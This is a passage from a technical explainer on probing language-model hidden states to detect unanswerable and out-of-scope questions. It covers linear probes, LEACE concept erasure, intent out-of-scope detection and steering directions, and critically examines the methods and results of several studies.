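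The same rule applies to the penalty strength, the threshold, and even the averages used for standardizing. When labelled questions are scarce, researchers often use *cross-validation*. They divide the questions into, for example, five parts, fit the probe on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. Kamiński and colleagues choose the penalty with a second round of cross-validation inside the training data, so the questions that produce the final score don't influence that choice.

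Test data can also leak into the training data through near-copies. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training data and the other in the test data. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was then 0.244, far below chance, because the most similar training example always had the wrong label. Keeping each pair together raised accuracy to 0.56. In other datasets, near-copies share a label, so the leak inflates the probe's accuracy. SUM also needs careful splitting, because it pairs altered mathematics problems with their originals. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly keeps all the hidden states from one piece of written reasoning on the same side of the split.

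### Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment

The best-known probes for unanswerable questions come from Slobodkin and colleagues, who investigated whether a model's hidden states indicate that a question has no answer even when the model invents one. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue.

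For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token. Averaging the hidden states over all generated tokens worked less well in early tests. The researchers collected hidden states twice, once with a plain prompt that only asked for an answer and once with a hint prompt.

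The baseline was a probe on the model's first layer, where a token's vector doesn't yet reflect the text around it. This probe got F1 scores between 15 and 48 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 75 to 90 for the last layer under the plain prompt. But this baseline is too weak, because flagging every question as unanswerable would score higher on all three datasets.

Slobodkin and colleagues also measured how often the models abstained in their replies, using the same test questions and F1 score. They report these results separately and leave the comparison with the probes to later research. The table shows both sets of results side by side. None of the prompts include worked examples, and the probe scores are for the plain prompt.

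| Dataset | Model | Plain prompt | Hint prompt | Probe | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 66.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5-xxl | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| Natural Questions | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
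| MuSiQue | Flan-T5-xxl | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 57.4 |
| MuSiQue | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 57.4 |

The plain prompt does far worse than the probe on every dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, the hint prompt, which adds one sentence allowing the model to abstain, beats the probe for all three models. On Natural Questions, the hint prompt and the probe have similar scores, and neither does much better than flagging every question as unanswerable. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, the probe leads by 3 points for Flan-T5-xxl, 11 for Flan-UL2 and 21 for OPT-IML. The hint prompt for OPT-IML does worse there than flagging every question.

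Slobodkin and colleagues also used labels to choose the hint prompt, though less than they did for the probe. They tried three wordings on 400 labelled questions from each dataset and kept the best. On SQuAD 2.0, Flan-T5-xxl gave the expected reply 85.0% of the time when told to write "unanswerable", but only 60.5% when told to write "IDK". On MuSiQue, adding two worked examples, one of them unanswerable, raised Flan-UL2's F1 from 67.3 to 72.1 but cut OPT-IML's from 54.1 to 27.5.

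Hints lowered the quality of the models' answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3 points, measured by how many words they shared with the correct answer. F1 for unanswerable questions doesn't measure this drop. A probe doesn't change the answers, but an assistant that withholds every flagged answer would lose some correct ones, and the study doesn't report how many.

### Does the model know but not say?

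With a plain prompt, Flan-T5-xxl scores 5.7 on Natural Questions by its replies and 86.1 by a probe on its hidden states. This gap alone does not show that the model knows a question is unanswerable and hides it. The plain prompt asks for an answer and never mentions declining, so the low score partly reflects how literally the model follows the instruction. When the prompt offers the option of declining, the gap almost disappears on Natural Questions, and on SQuAD 2.0 the replies score higher than the probe. Slobodkin and colleagues also note that this hint reduces the mismatch between output and hidden states.

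Even under the plain prompt, the model's candidate replies, as well as its hidden states, contained information about whether a question was answerable. The researchers used *beam search*, which builds several candidate replies in parallel and normally returns the most probable one. They changed the rule so that the model abstained if any candidate was an abstention, such as "unanswerable" or "I don't know". With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 65.4, which suggests that in many cases the second or third candidate was an abstention. The score kept rising with more candidates, and the quality of answers to answerable questions fell by at most about nine points across the models and datasets.

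Slobodkin and colleagues reduced the models' hidden states to three dimensions and plotted them. Unanswerable questions that a model had answered anyway formed a separate group between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined. The researchers interpret this position as a sign of uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than that the model knew the questions were unanswerable and answered them anyway.

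That leaves MuSiQue as the best evidence for knowledge that the models don't express, especially in OPT-IML. On this dataset, the hint prompt changed OPT-IML's replies and also raised the probe's F1 from 75.5 to 84.9, while the other two models' probe scores hardly changed. So the hint made unanswerable questions easier to detect from OPT-IML's hidden states, but the model's replies still didn't reflect much of that information. Alternatively, the probe may have learned something from its 800 MuSiQue training questions about how the dataset's creators and the researchers constructed the unanswerable ones. The F1 scores alone can't rule this out.

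Testing each probe on the other two datasets partly addresses this objection. Scores fell but stayed well above those of the first layer, and Kamiński and colleagues later replicated the transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue on 2026 models, so quirks of a single dataset can't explain the whole result. But the first layer is a weak baseline here too, and Yen's study suggests that probes with random weights would be a better one. On 170 claims of a new kind, Yen's trained probe had an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, while the middle 95% of scores with random weights ran from 0.09 to 0.91. Some groups of texts differ in so many ways that even a random probe can separate them well. Slobodkin and colleagues' much larger test sets make chance less of a concern, but comparing their probes with random ones would have shown how much of the transfer came from training.

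### Erasing the answerability direction

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Flan-UL2 uses the information about answerability, Slobodkin and colleagues removed it from the hidden state, a technique called *concept erasure*, and checked whether the replies changed. They used *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023).

LEACE relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. The "if" direction follows because the loss that logistic regression minimizes is *convex*, so replacing the predictions for a class with their average never increases the average loss. A linear classifier would therefore do at least as well if we replaced every hidden state with the average of its class. If those averages are identical, the classifier receives the same vector every time,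 so its guess is constant.

So the method has to make the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. In the example with four questions, the unanswerable ones average (2.5, 1.5) and the answerable ones (1.5, 2.5), a difference of (1, −1). (This difference can also serve as a detector, as in the work of Lavi and colleagues.) Removing each hidden state's component along (1, −1) moves A and C to (0.5, 0.5) and B and D to (3.5, 3.5). The probe can no longer tell A from C or B from D, but the difference between small and large values remains.

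Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, and their numbers are correlated. LEACE handles this in three steps. It rescales the data so that all directions vary equally, removes the part that correlates with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. In symbols,

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the labels.

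Slobodkin and colleagues fitted this formula to Flan-UL2's last layer, using SQuAD 2.0 training questions and the plain prompt. They then applied it on test questions while the model generated its first token. F1 for abstaining fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Under the modified beam search it fell from 65.4 to 32.7, so the abstentions had largely disappeared from the second and third choices too. On answerable questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

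The result is strong evidence that the erased direction affects what the model writes. It is less clear whether the direction represents answerability itself, because the test erased it at the last layer, where the model computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the hidden state's components. If erasure makes the average hidden state the same for answerable and unanswerable questions, it also makes each word's average score the same for both. Abstaining words such as "unanswerable" then lose any average advantage they had on unanswerable questions, so F1 should fall even if the direction encodes only a tendency to write those words. Erasing the direction at an earlier layer, before the output words are determined, would be a more informative test.

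The experiment also lacks two controls that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased grammatical information from BERT, an older model that predicts words in a sentence, and checked whether its predictions got worse. A linear probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information didn't make word prediction worse, so BERT didn't need it at that point. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

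The first control removes the same number of random directions. For parts of speech, this alone cut accuracy to 56%, so almost half of the drop in accuracy came from removing a large amount of information of any kind. The second control restores the erased property, with some retraining, to test whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the erasure must have removed other information too.

The lack of a random-direction control is probably not a serious problem for the Flan-UL2 result. Elazar and colleagues used an older erasure method that removed hundreds of directions, while LEACE needs to remove only one for a yes/no property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) ran the control with both methods on BERT. In one comparison, random removal lowered word-prediction accuracy from 57.0% to 56.5% in the LEACE version and to 9.2% in the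 older method's version. The second control matters more here because the erased direction may well carry something that only correlates with answerability, such as the model's confidence in its first word.

### Predicting the model's own errors

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended probing beyond questions about a passage. They had Llama 2 7B respond to prompts from more than 700 datasets, covering 15 kinds of task such as translation, summarization and question answering. They scored each response with three automatic measures and used a prompt for training only when all three agreed that the response was good or that it was bad. The label therefore shows whether this model made something up, not whether the question had an answer.

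Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe, that took the hidden state of the prompt's last token as input. It predicted the labels with an average accuracy of 84.3%, and deeper layers worked better than earlier ones. Asking Llama 2 whether it could respond accurately was much less useful, because it nearly always answered yes. The classifier took 0.05 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a response.

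Some of this accuracy probably reflects how difficult the prompts were in general, as with P(IK). When Ji and colleagues predicted Llama 2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B, accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. The classifier also failed to carry over between kinds of task. After training on translation, it was right about only 37.5% of the question-answering prompts, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

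## Flagging out-of-scope questions from a special token's embedding

Many probes use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which may be a colon or a word such as "Answer". Peng and colleagues instead add a special token after the question and the document, and train a classifier on its hidden state. This hidden state serves as an *embedding*, a vector that stands for the whole text.

### Why a token at the end can summarize the input

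Layers move information between tokens by *attention*. To update one token, a layer computes a query vector $q$ from that token's hidden state. It also computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token $j$ that the update can draw on. It then adds a weighted average of the values to the token's hidden state:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

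The formula leaves out a scaling constant, and a real layer runs many copies of the calculation in parallel, each with different queries, keys and values. If three tokens have products $q \cdot k_j$ of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the update comes from the first token.

In a model that writes from left to right, each token's average covers only that token and the ones before it, so only a token at the end can contain information from both the whole soccer paragraph and the NBA question.

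For the same reason, adding a token at the end doesn't change the hidden states before it. Peng and colleagues leave the token's effect on the model's replies to future work, but a developer could avoid any effect by reading the token's hidden state and then deleting the token before the model replies.

A special token's hidden state can draw on the whole input and may still summarize it poorly. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, that state has only 4,096 numbers, and the model was trained to predict the next token rather than to summarize the input. Only an experiment can show whether the hidden state contains enough information to detect an out-of-scope question.

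### Inventing questions that a document almost answers

For that experiment, Peng and colleagues needed questions that closely resemble a document but ask for something it doesn't contain. They also wanted documents too recent for the models to have memorized. They collected 200 news articles from 2024 on each of ten topics and kept the opening sentences of each until the text passed 300 words. GPT-4o-mini then produced the out-of-scope questions:

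1. It listed the main factual claims in the document.
2. A program replaced a third of the claims with the word "(missing)".
3. GPT-4o-mini, now without the document, guessed what the missing claims were, and its guesses replaced the originals.
4. The program did the same with the other two thirds, then repeated the whole cycle, typically for three rounds, so that later guesses built on earlier ones.
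5. GPT-4o-mini removed any invented claim that the document or the original claims supported.
6. It wrote one question of 13 to 18 words about each remaining claim.
7. It checked the questions against the document and removed any that seemed answerable.

One of the articles reports on injuries in American football and mentions that Justin Jefferson of the Minnesota Vikings is fit to play. The question invented for it is about the Vikings' decision to draft Jefferson in 2020 despite his lack of speed, but the article doesn't mention the draft or his speed. The question also assumes that Jefferson is slow, so it may be a false-premise question as well.

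The out-of-scope questions resemble their source documents. When Peng and colleagues searched all 2,000 documents for each question, the best of five search systems ranked its source document first 56% of the time and in the top ten 85% of the time. An assistant that relies on search would therefore often retrieve a document that looks relevant but lacks the answer.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote answerable questions directly from each document. Six computer science graduate students labelled a sample of 216 questions by hand. Their labels matched the automatic ones on 205 questions (94.9%), so about one training label in twenty is probably wrong.

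### How models reply to these questions

Before testing detectors, Peng and colleagues measured how often models recognized out-of-scope questions in their ordinary replies. A reply counted as a success if it made clear that the document didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and its verdicts matched human labels for 98% of a hand-checked sample. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the six models.

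| Model | Plain prompt | Two worked examples | Step by step, with an instruction to say if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the 70B model's result in the last column to better reasoning. But the prompt for that column also tells the model to state explicitly when the document can't answer the question, and the plain prompt doesn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of this instruction. The test also includes no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

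### The classifier and its results

Developers of language models reserve some tokens for future use and never train the models on them. Peng and colleagues chose one of these tokens for each model. For Mistral 7B, they picked number 555 at random from a list of 768. They reasoned that a token with no meaning would collect information about the input without adding any of its own.

The model's input was an instruction such as "Can this document answer the question?", followed by the question, the document and the reserved token. The classifier, a small two-layer neural network, took the token's hidden state at the last layer as its input. It could learn curved boundaries, which logistic regression can't. It trained on about 15,000 automatically labeled questions. The researchers kept the version that did best on a separate validation set and tested it on the 216 human-labeled questions.

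For comparison, Peng and colleagues prompted each model to explain its reasoning and finish with "Yes" or "No". With this method, accuracy rose with model size. The team could train classifiers for only three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each classifier was more accurate than prompting the same model. The 3B model's classifier was about as accurate as prompting Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o-mini. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states contain the information needed to detect out-of-scope questions even when the model fails to detect them when prompted.

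### Weaknesses in the comparison

The experiment shows that a developer with thousands of labelled questions can get a good detector from a small model. It is much weaker evidence that a model's hidden states contain information that asking the model can't reveal, because the classifier had about 15,000 labelled examples and the prompt had none. Examples clearly matter on this dataset, since two of them raised the success rates in the table by 11 to 49 points. A fairer test would give the prompt some examples, or use the same labels to set a threshold on the answer margin.

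The prompt also differed from the instruction in the classifier's input, which asked whether the question was answerable. The prompt asked whether the question mentioned "people, locations, organizations, or other entities" that were absent from the document. The football article records how many passes Jefferson's quarterback threw to him in Week 2, but not how many yards he gained. A question about those yards would name only people and events in the article, so a model that followed the prompt literally would reply "No" and be marked wrong.

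GPT-4o-mini's score is too high because it was tested with the same prompt it had used in step 7 to remove questions that seemed answerable. That step had already removed most of the out-of-scope questions that GPT-4o-mini would have missed in the test. Human labels can correct mistakes in the remaining questions but can't restore the removed ones. The filter also shaped the training labels, so the classifiers partly learned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's judgments. This makes it less surprising that the 3B classifier came close to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

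The wording of a question may also reveal its label. Answerable and out-of-scope questions both have 13 to 18 words, so length is of little use in telling them apart. But GPT-4o-mini was told to make answerable questions clear and thought-provoking, without naming anything outside the document, and to make out-of-scope questions "intentionally confusing". A classifier could learn to recognize the confusing style without comparing the question with the document.

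Two results suggest that style isn't the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues trained another classifier on separate embeddings of the question and the document from a small sentence model, and it did worse than every other method. A classifier on the hidden states of GPT-2, a much older and weaker language model, did no better than guessing. GPT-2's hidden states carry a lot of information about wording, so an obvious difference in style should have helped the classifier. However, the GPT-2 test was exploratory, and training may have failed for some other reason. A bag-of-words baseline trained on the questions alone would test the objection directly.

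The test set is also small, with only 216 questions, so a detector that gets 90% of them right has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. Comparing two detectors on the same questions is more precise, but small differences are still unreliable. For example, if they disagree on 20 questions and the classifier is right on 14 of those, its accuracy is 3.7 points higher, but two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. The classifier won with all three models, which adds a little evidence, but less than three separate tests would because the questions were the same each time.

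The choice of token seems to matter less than the blank-buffer argument implies. Peng and colleagues got similar results with the token that marks the end of a text, which already has a learned meaning. A reserved token isn't fully neutral either, because it starts with its own vector, which the model's layers process with weights learned from other tokens. A comparison with the prompt's ordinary last token, which can also draw on the whole input, would be more useful. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that appending a token helps.

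### Requests that a dialogue system can't handle

Developers of customer-service assistants faced a similar problem before language models became common. These assistants sort each request into one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as tracking an order or asking about a discount. A request that fits none of these intents is out of scope, even if anyone could answer it. Scope depends on the list of intents, so there may be no document involved.

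*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a standard test of out-of-scope detection. It has 150 intents and a set of requests that match none of them. The best classifier of the time, based on BERT, sorted at least 96% of the requests that matched an intent correctly. But the best system caught only 66% of out-of-scope requests, even with many out-of-scope examples to train on.

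Larger models still missed many out-of-scope requests when prompted. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven models from Anthropic and Mistral, giving them a description of each intent and similar past requests. Averaged over six datasets of real requests, out-of-scope recall ranged from 0.25 for Claude v1 Instant to 0.64 for Mistral Large. In another experiment with requests about laptops, detection got worse as the list of intents grew longer and as each intent became broader.

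That result led Arora and colleagues to separate the task into two steps. First, the model picks the best intent from a list that has no out-of-scope option. Then a program takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and compares it with stored hidden states from training requests with that intent. The measure is *cosine similarity*, which depends only on the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

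Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the average similarity falls below a threshold, the system rejects the request. Unlike Peng and colleagues' classifier, this method doesn't train on out-of-scope examples, which are hard to collect because users can ask for anything. It added about 0.3 seconds per request on an older graphics processor.

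*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses an embedding to decide which requests need a language model. DistilBERT, a small, fast classifier, first picks an intent. The embedding comes from a special token at the start of DistilBERT's input. This token can draw on the whole request because tokens in BERT-family models can use the tokens both before and after them. A second program rebuilds the embedding from typical patterns it learned from supported requests. If the rebuilding error is large, the request is unusual and goes to Llama 3.1 8B, which chooses among DistilBERT's three best intents and "out of scope".

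Zaera and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama for this choice without any real out-of-scope requests. They took five supported requests for each intent and made two training examples from each request. In the first, the options were DistilBERT's three best guesses and the label was the correct intent. In the second, the options were three random wrong intents and the label was "out of scope".

Both methods have been tested on three public datasets of requests to live chatbots. SOFMattress comes from a mattress shop, Curekart from a seller of fitness supplements, and PowerPlay11 from a gaming site. The table compares the two methods with an ordinary prompt for Mistral 7B, the model that Arora and colleagues used for their two-step method. In-scope accuracy is the share of supported requests that the system assigned to the correct intent.

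| Dataset | Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | Prompt | 0.842 | 0.465 |
| SOFMattress | Stored examples | 0.767 | 0.715 |
| SOFMattress | Routing to Llama | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| Curekart | Prompt | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Curekart | Stored examples | 0.736 | 0.782 |
| Curekart | Routing to Llama | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| PowerPlay11 | Prompt | 0.689 | 0.205 |
| PowerPlay11 | Stored examples | 0.411 | 0.950 |
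| PowerPlay11 | Routing to Llama | 0.557 | 0.748 |

Comparing hidden states with stored examples catches many more out-of-scope requests than the prompt does, but it also rejects more supported ones. Rejecting more often doesn't fully explain the improvement. On Curekart, a system that used the prompt and then rejected extra requests at random would have to reject 65% of those it had accepted to reach a recall of 0.782. Its in-scope accuracy would fall to 0.30, compared with 0.736 for the two-step method. It is less clear that the improvement comes from the language model's hidden states, because Arora and colleagues didn't try the second step with embeddings from a small sentence model, which might have worked as well.

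The PowerPlay11 scores depend heavily on how common out-of-scope requests are. Zaera and colleagues point out that such requests make up about 68% of that test set. The two-step method handles 78% of all requests in the set correctly, and the prompt handles 36%. If 5% of requests were out of scope and the rates in the table stayed the same, the two-step method would handle 44% correctly and the prompt 66%.

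Routing had a slightly higher average F1 than the two-step method (0.761 compared with 0.752). It scored higher on SOFMattress (0.784 and 0.751) and Curekart (0.791 and 0.766), but lower on PowerPlay11 (0.710 and 0.739). The 0.761 is the best result from several routing thresholds, and the two systems use different language models. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference, since the same routing system scored 0.628 with a Llama that had not been fine-tuned.

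The routing threshold also limits recall. DistilBERT can't label a request out of scope, so the system misses every such request that doesn't reach Llama. On Curekart, only 70% of out-of-scope requests reached Llama at the threshold that sent it the fewest requests, while 96% did at the strictest threshold, which required more computation. On 6,492 requests from Zaera and colleagues' commercial system, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.403 to 0.698 when every request went to Llama. Precision stayed near 0.51, so about half of the flagged requests were in scope.

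More recent work suggests that cosine similarity makes poor use of hidden states. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on Llama 2 7B, an old model by 2026. Its own method fits a logistic-regression probe to the last token's hidden state at every layer and keeps the layer that works best on development data. The hardest test divided Banking77, a set of questions to a bank, into 38 supported intents and 39 unsupported ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.958. Cosine similarity had 0.418, which is worse than guessing, because unsupported requests tended to look more familiar than supported ones.

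Unlike cosine similarity, the probe was trained on examples of unsupported requests, which gave it an advantage. In the easier tests, these examples came from a different dataset than the test requests. For Banking77, Li and colleagues name only one set of unsupported intents, so the probe probably trained on the same kinds of request it had to detect. Its score of 0.958 may therefore be higher than it would get on new kinds of request.

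Li and colleagues set the threshold using supported requests alone. They score $M$ supported requests that played no part in training and choose a threshold that only a small share $\varepsilon$ of them exceed. If future supported requests resemble these, the chance of wrongly rejecting one is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 199 requests and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 5.5%. The formula does not guarantee how many unsupported requests the detector catches. On Banking77, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of unsupported requests would also reject 18% of supported ones.

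They also tried a simpler detector that uses the same labelled examples but only one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of unsupported and supported requests. It nearly matched the probe when the two kinds of request came from different datasets, with AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.977. On Banking77, where both kinds are questions to a bank, its AUROC was only 0.700.

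## Detecting unanswerable questions with a single direction

Lavi and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) also take the difference between two average hidden states, but use it to detect unanswerable questions. They compute many such vectors and keep the one that is most effective at making the model abstain.

### Finding the direction

Chat models wrap every prompt in a *template*, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Lavi and colleagues take hidden states from the template tokens after the prompt. They use a hint prompt with "unanswerable" as the reply for abstaining. The method has six steps:

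1. For each layer and template token, average the hidden states of the unanswerable training questions and subtract the average for the answerable ones. The result is a candidate vector, $v = \bar{h}_{\text{unans}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ans}}$.
2. Take a separate set of validation questions. Add a candidate to each question's hidden state at the same layer and token, so that $h$ becomes $h + v$, and let the model continue from there. This is called *steering*.
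3. Record the probability $p$ that the reply now starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".
4. Do this for every candidate, keep the one with the highest steering score (defined below), and scale it to length 1. Call it $\hat{v}$.
5. Score a new question by its *projection* on this direction, $\hat{v} \cdot h$, which measures how far its hidden state lies along $\hat{v}$.
6. Flag the question if its score is above a threshold chosen on the validation questions.

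The steering score is the average log-odds of "un" over the $K$ validation questions:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Suppose there are two validation questions. If one candidate raises $p$ to 0.9 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, its score is (2.20 + 0)/2 = 1.10. If another candidate raises $p$ to 0.7 on both, its score is 0.85, so the method keeps the first candidate.

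For Llama-3-8B, the selected direction came from layer 16 of 32 and the last template token on every dataset. For Gemma-3-12B, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48. Adding the scores from the two best candidates raised average F1 only slightly, from 72.6 to 73.3.

Steps 2 to 4 don't use the validation questions' labels, so the steering score favors a vector that makes the model abstain on every question, including those it could answer. Lavi and colleagues didn't compare this selection method with the more obvious one of keeping the candidate that best classifies the validation questions.

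### How projection differs from logistic regression

Suppose again that a hidden state has only two numbers. In this table, A to D are training questions and E to H come from a new dataset.

| Question | Kind | Hidden state | Projection | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unanswerable | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | Unanswerable | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| C | Answerable | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | Answerable | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
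| E | Unanswerable | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| F | Unanswerable | (3, 4) | 3 | −1 |
| G | Answerable | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| H | Answerable | (1, 4) | 1 | −3 |

The training averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so $v = (2, 0)$ and $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$. The projection is therefore the first number. A and D both project to 2, so no threshold separates the two classes.

Logistic regression with a light penalty does better on the training questions. Its weights are proportional to (1, −1), so it subtracts the second number from the first. Within each class the two numbers rise and fall together, and the subtraction cancels that variation. Every unanswerable training question scores 2 and every answerable one scores 0.

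In the new dataset, the two numbers are no longer correlated, so the subtraction adds noise, and the answerable question G scores higher than the unanswerable question F. The projection separates all four new questions because it doesn't depend on that correlation.

In general, the *covariance* matrix $\Sigma$ records how the numbers in a hidden state vary together within each class. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best weights for telling them apart are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$, and logistic regression approaches them as the training data grows. With a few thousand numbers per hidden state and fewer training questions than numbers, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so researchers add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal:

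$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

For the four training questions, this gives weights proportional to $(1+\lambda, -1)$. A tiny $\lambda$ gives the logistic-regression weights, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means.

Ignoring covariance can make detection much worse on familiar data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested this on hallucinated answers, not unanswerable questions. Projection had an average AUROC of 0.834 across three models and three datasets, while regularized logistic regression had 0.952. A method that uses a conservative estimate of the covariance $\Sigma$ reached 0.920, so most of the gap came from ignoring covariance. When they removed the difference of means from the hidden states, detection fell to chance. As with LEACE, this was nearly inevitable for a linear classifier.

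### Results within and across datasets

Lavi and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepliQA. RepliQA's questions are about documents specially written by people and not available on the web, so a model can't have memorized the answers. They took 4,000 questions from each dataset, half of them unanswerable, and used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. For comparison, they trained a logistic-regression classifier like the one in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment.

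When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the classifier was slightly better. These are averages over the four datasets, in percent:

| Model | Detector | Recall | Macro-average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Classifier | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Direction | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Classifier | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Direction | 81.9 | 82.4 |

On datasets not used in training, the classifier's recall fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The difference in F1 was smaller. The direction had the higher F1 by 1.8 to 11.9 points on average when the new dataset was SQuAD 2.0, RepliQA or Natural Questions, but the classifier was ahead by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue.

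Recall makes the direction look more robust than it is, because a detector that flags almost every question has high recall. Llama's SQuAD direction, for example, flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but also 83.6% of its answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction flagged only 18.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions. When recall is averaged over all pairs of datasets, the high recall in the first case partly offsets the low recall in the second, even though the detector is useless in both.

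Some of the direction's advantage may also come from the layer. Slobodkin and colleagues' design uses the last layer, while the chosen directions come from near the middle. If the classifier in this comparison also used the last layer, either the choice of layer or the fitted weights could have hurt its performance on new datasets. Training a classifier on layer 16 would show which one was responsible.

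### What a new threshold repairs

A direction often still ranks the questions well on a new dataset, but the old threshold no longer separates answerable from unanswerable questions well. Lavi and colleagues kept each direction but chose a new threshold using the new dataset's 800 validation questions. The table shows Llama's macro-average F1 before and after this change, calculated from the scores they report for each class.

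| Source of the direction | SQuAD 2.0 | RepliQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 92 → 91 | 76 → 77 | 49 → 77 |
| RepliQA | 81 → 81 | 96 | 76 → 78 | 52 → 75 |
| Natural Questions | 80 → 80 | 91 → 91 | 79 | 57 → 58 |
| MuSiQue | 51 → 83 | 65 → 91 | 57 → 77 | 77 |

The large gains all involve MuSiQue. With a new threshold, the direction computed from MuSiQue works about as well on SQuAD as the one computed from SQuAD. Across both models, directions with reset thresholds scored only 2.6% lower on average than directions computed from the test dataset.

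The Natural Questions direction is an exception. Resetting the threshold hardly improved its score on MuSiQue, where it still flagged 71% of the answerable questions. By the closest-point rule, that is no better than flagging questions at random. Lavi and colleagues' plots show that the direction ranks MuSiQue questions better than chance, so the rule should have produced a better threshold. The same direction also improved normally on Gemma. The figures for this one case may therefore contain a mistake.

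Choosing the new threshold requires labeled questions from the new dataset, which a developer may not have. Lavi and colleagues used 800 labeled questions to choose each threshold, as many as Slobodkin and colleagues used to train an entire probe. Far fewer would probably be enough, since a threshold is only one number, but they didn't test how few.

Resetting the direction's threshold also makes the comparison with the classifier uneven. With the new threshold, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 pairs of datasets on Llama and 10 of 12 on Gemma. But the classifier kept its old threshold and might have improved just as much with a new one. It would have been fairer to compare AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

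### Other kinds of question, and wrong labels

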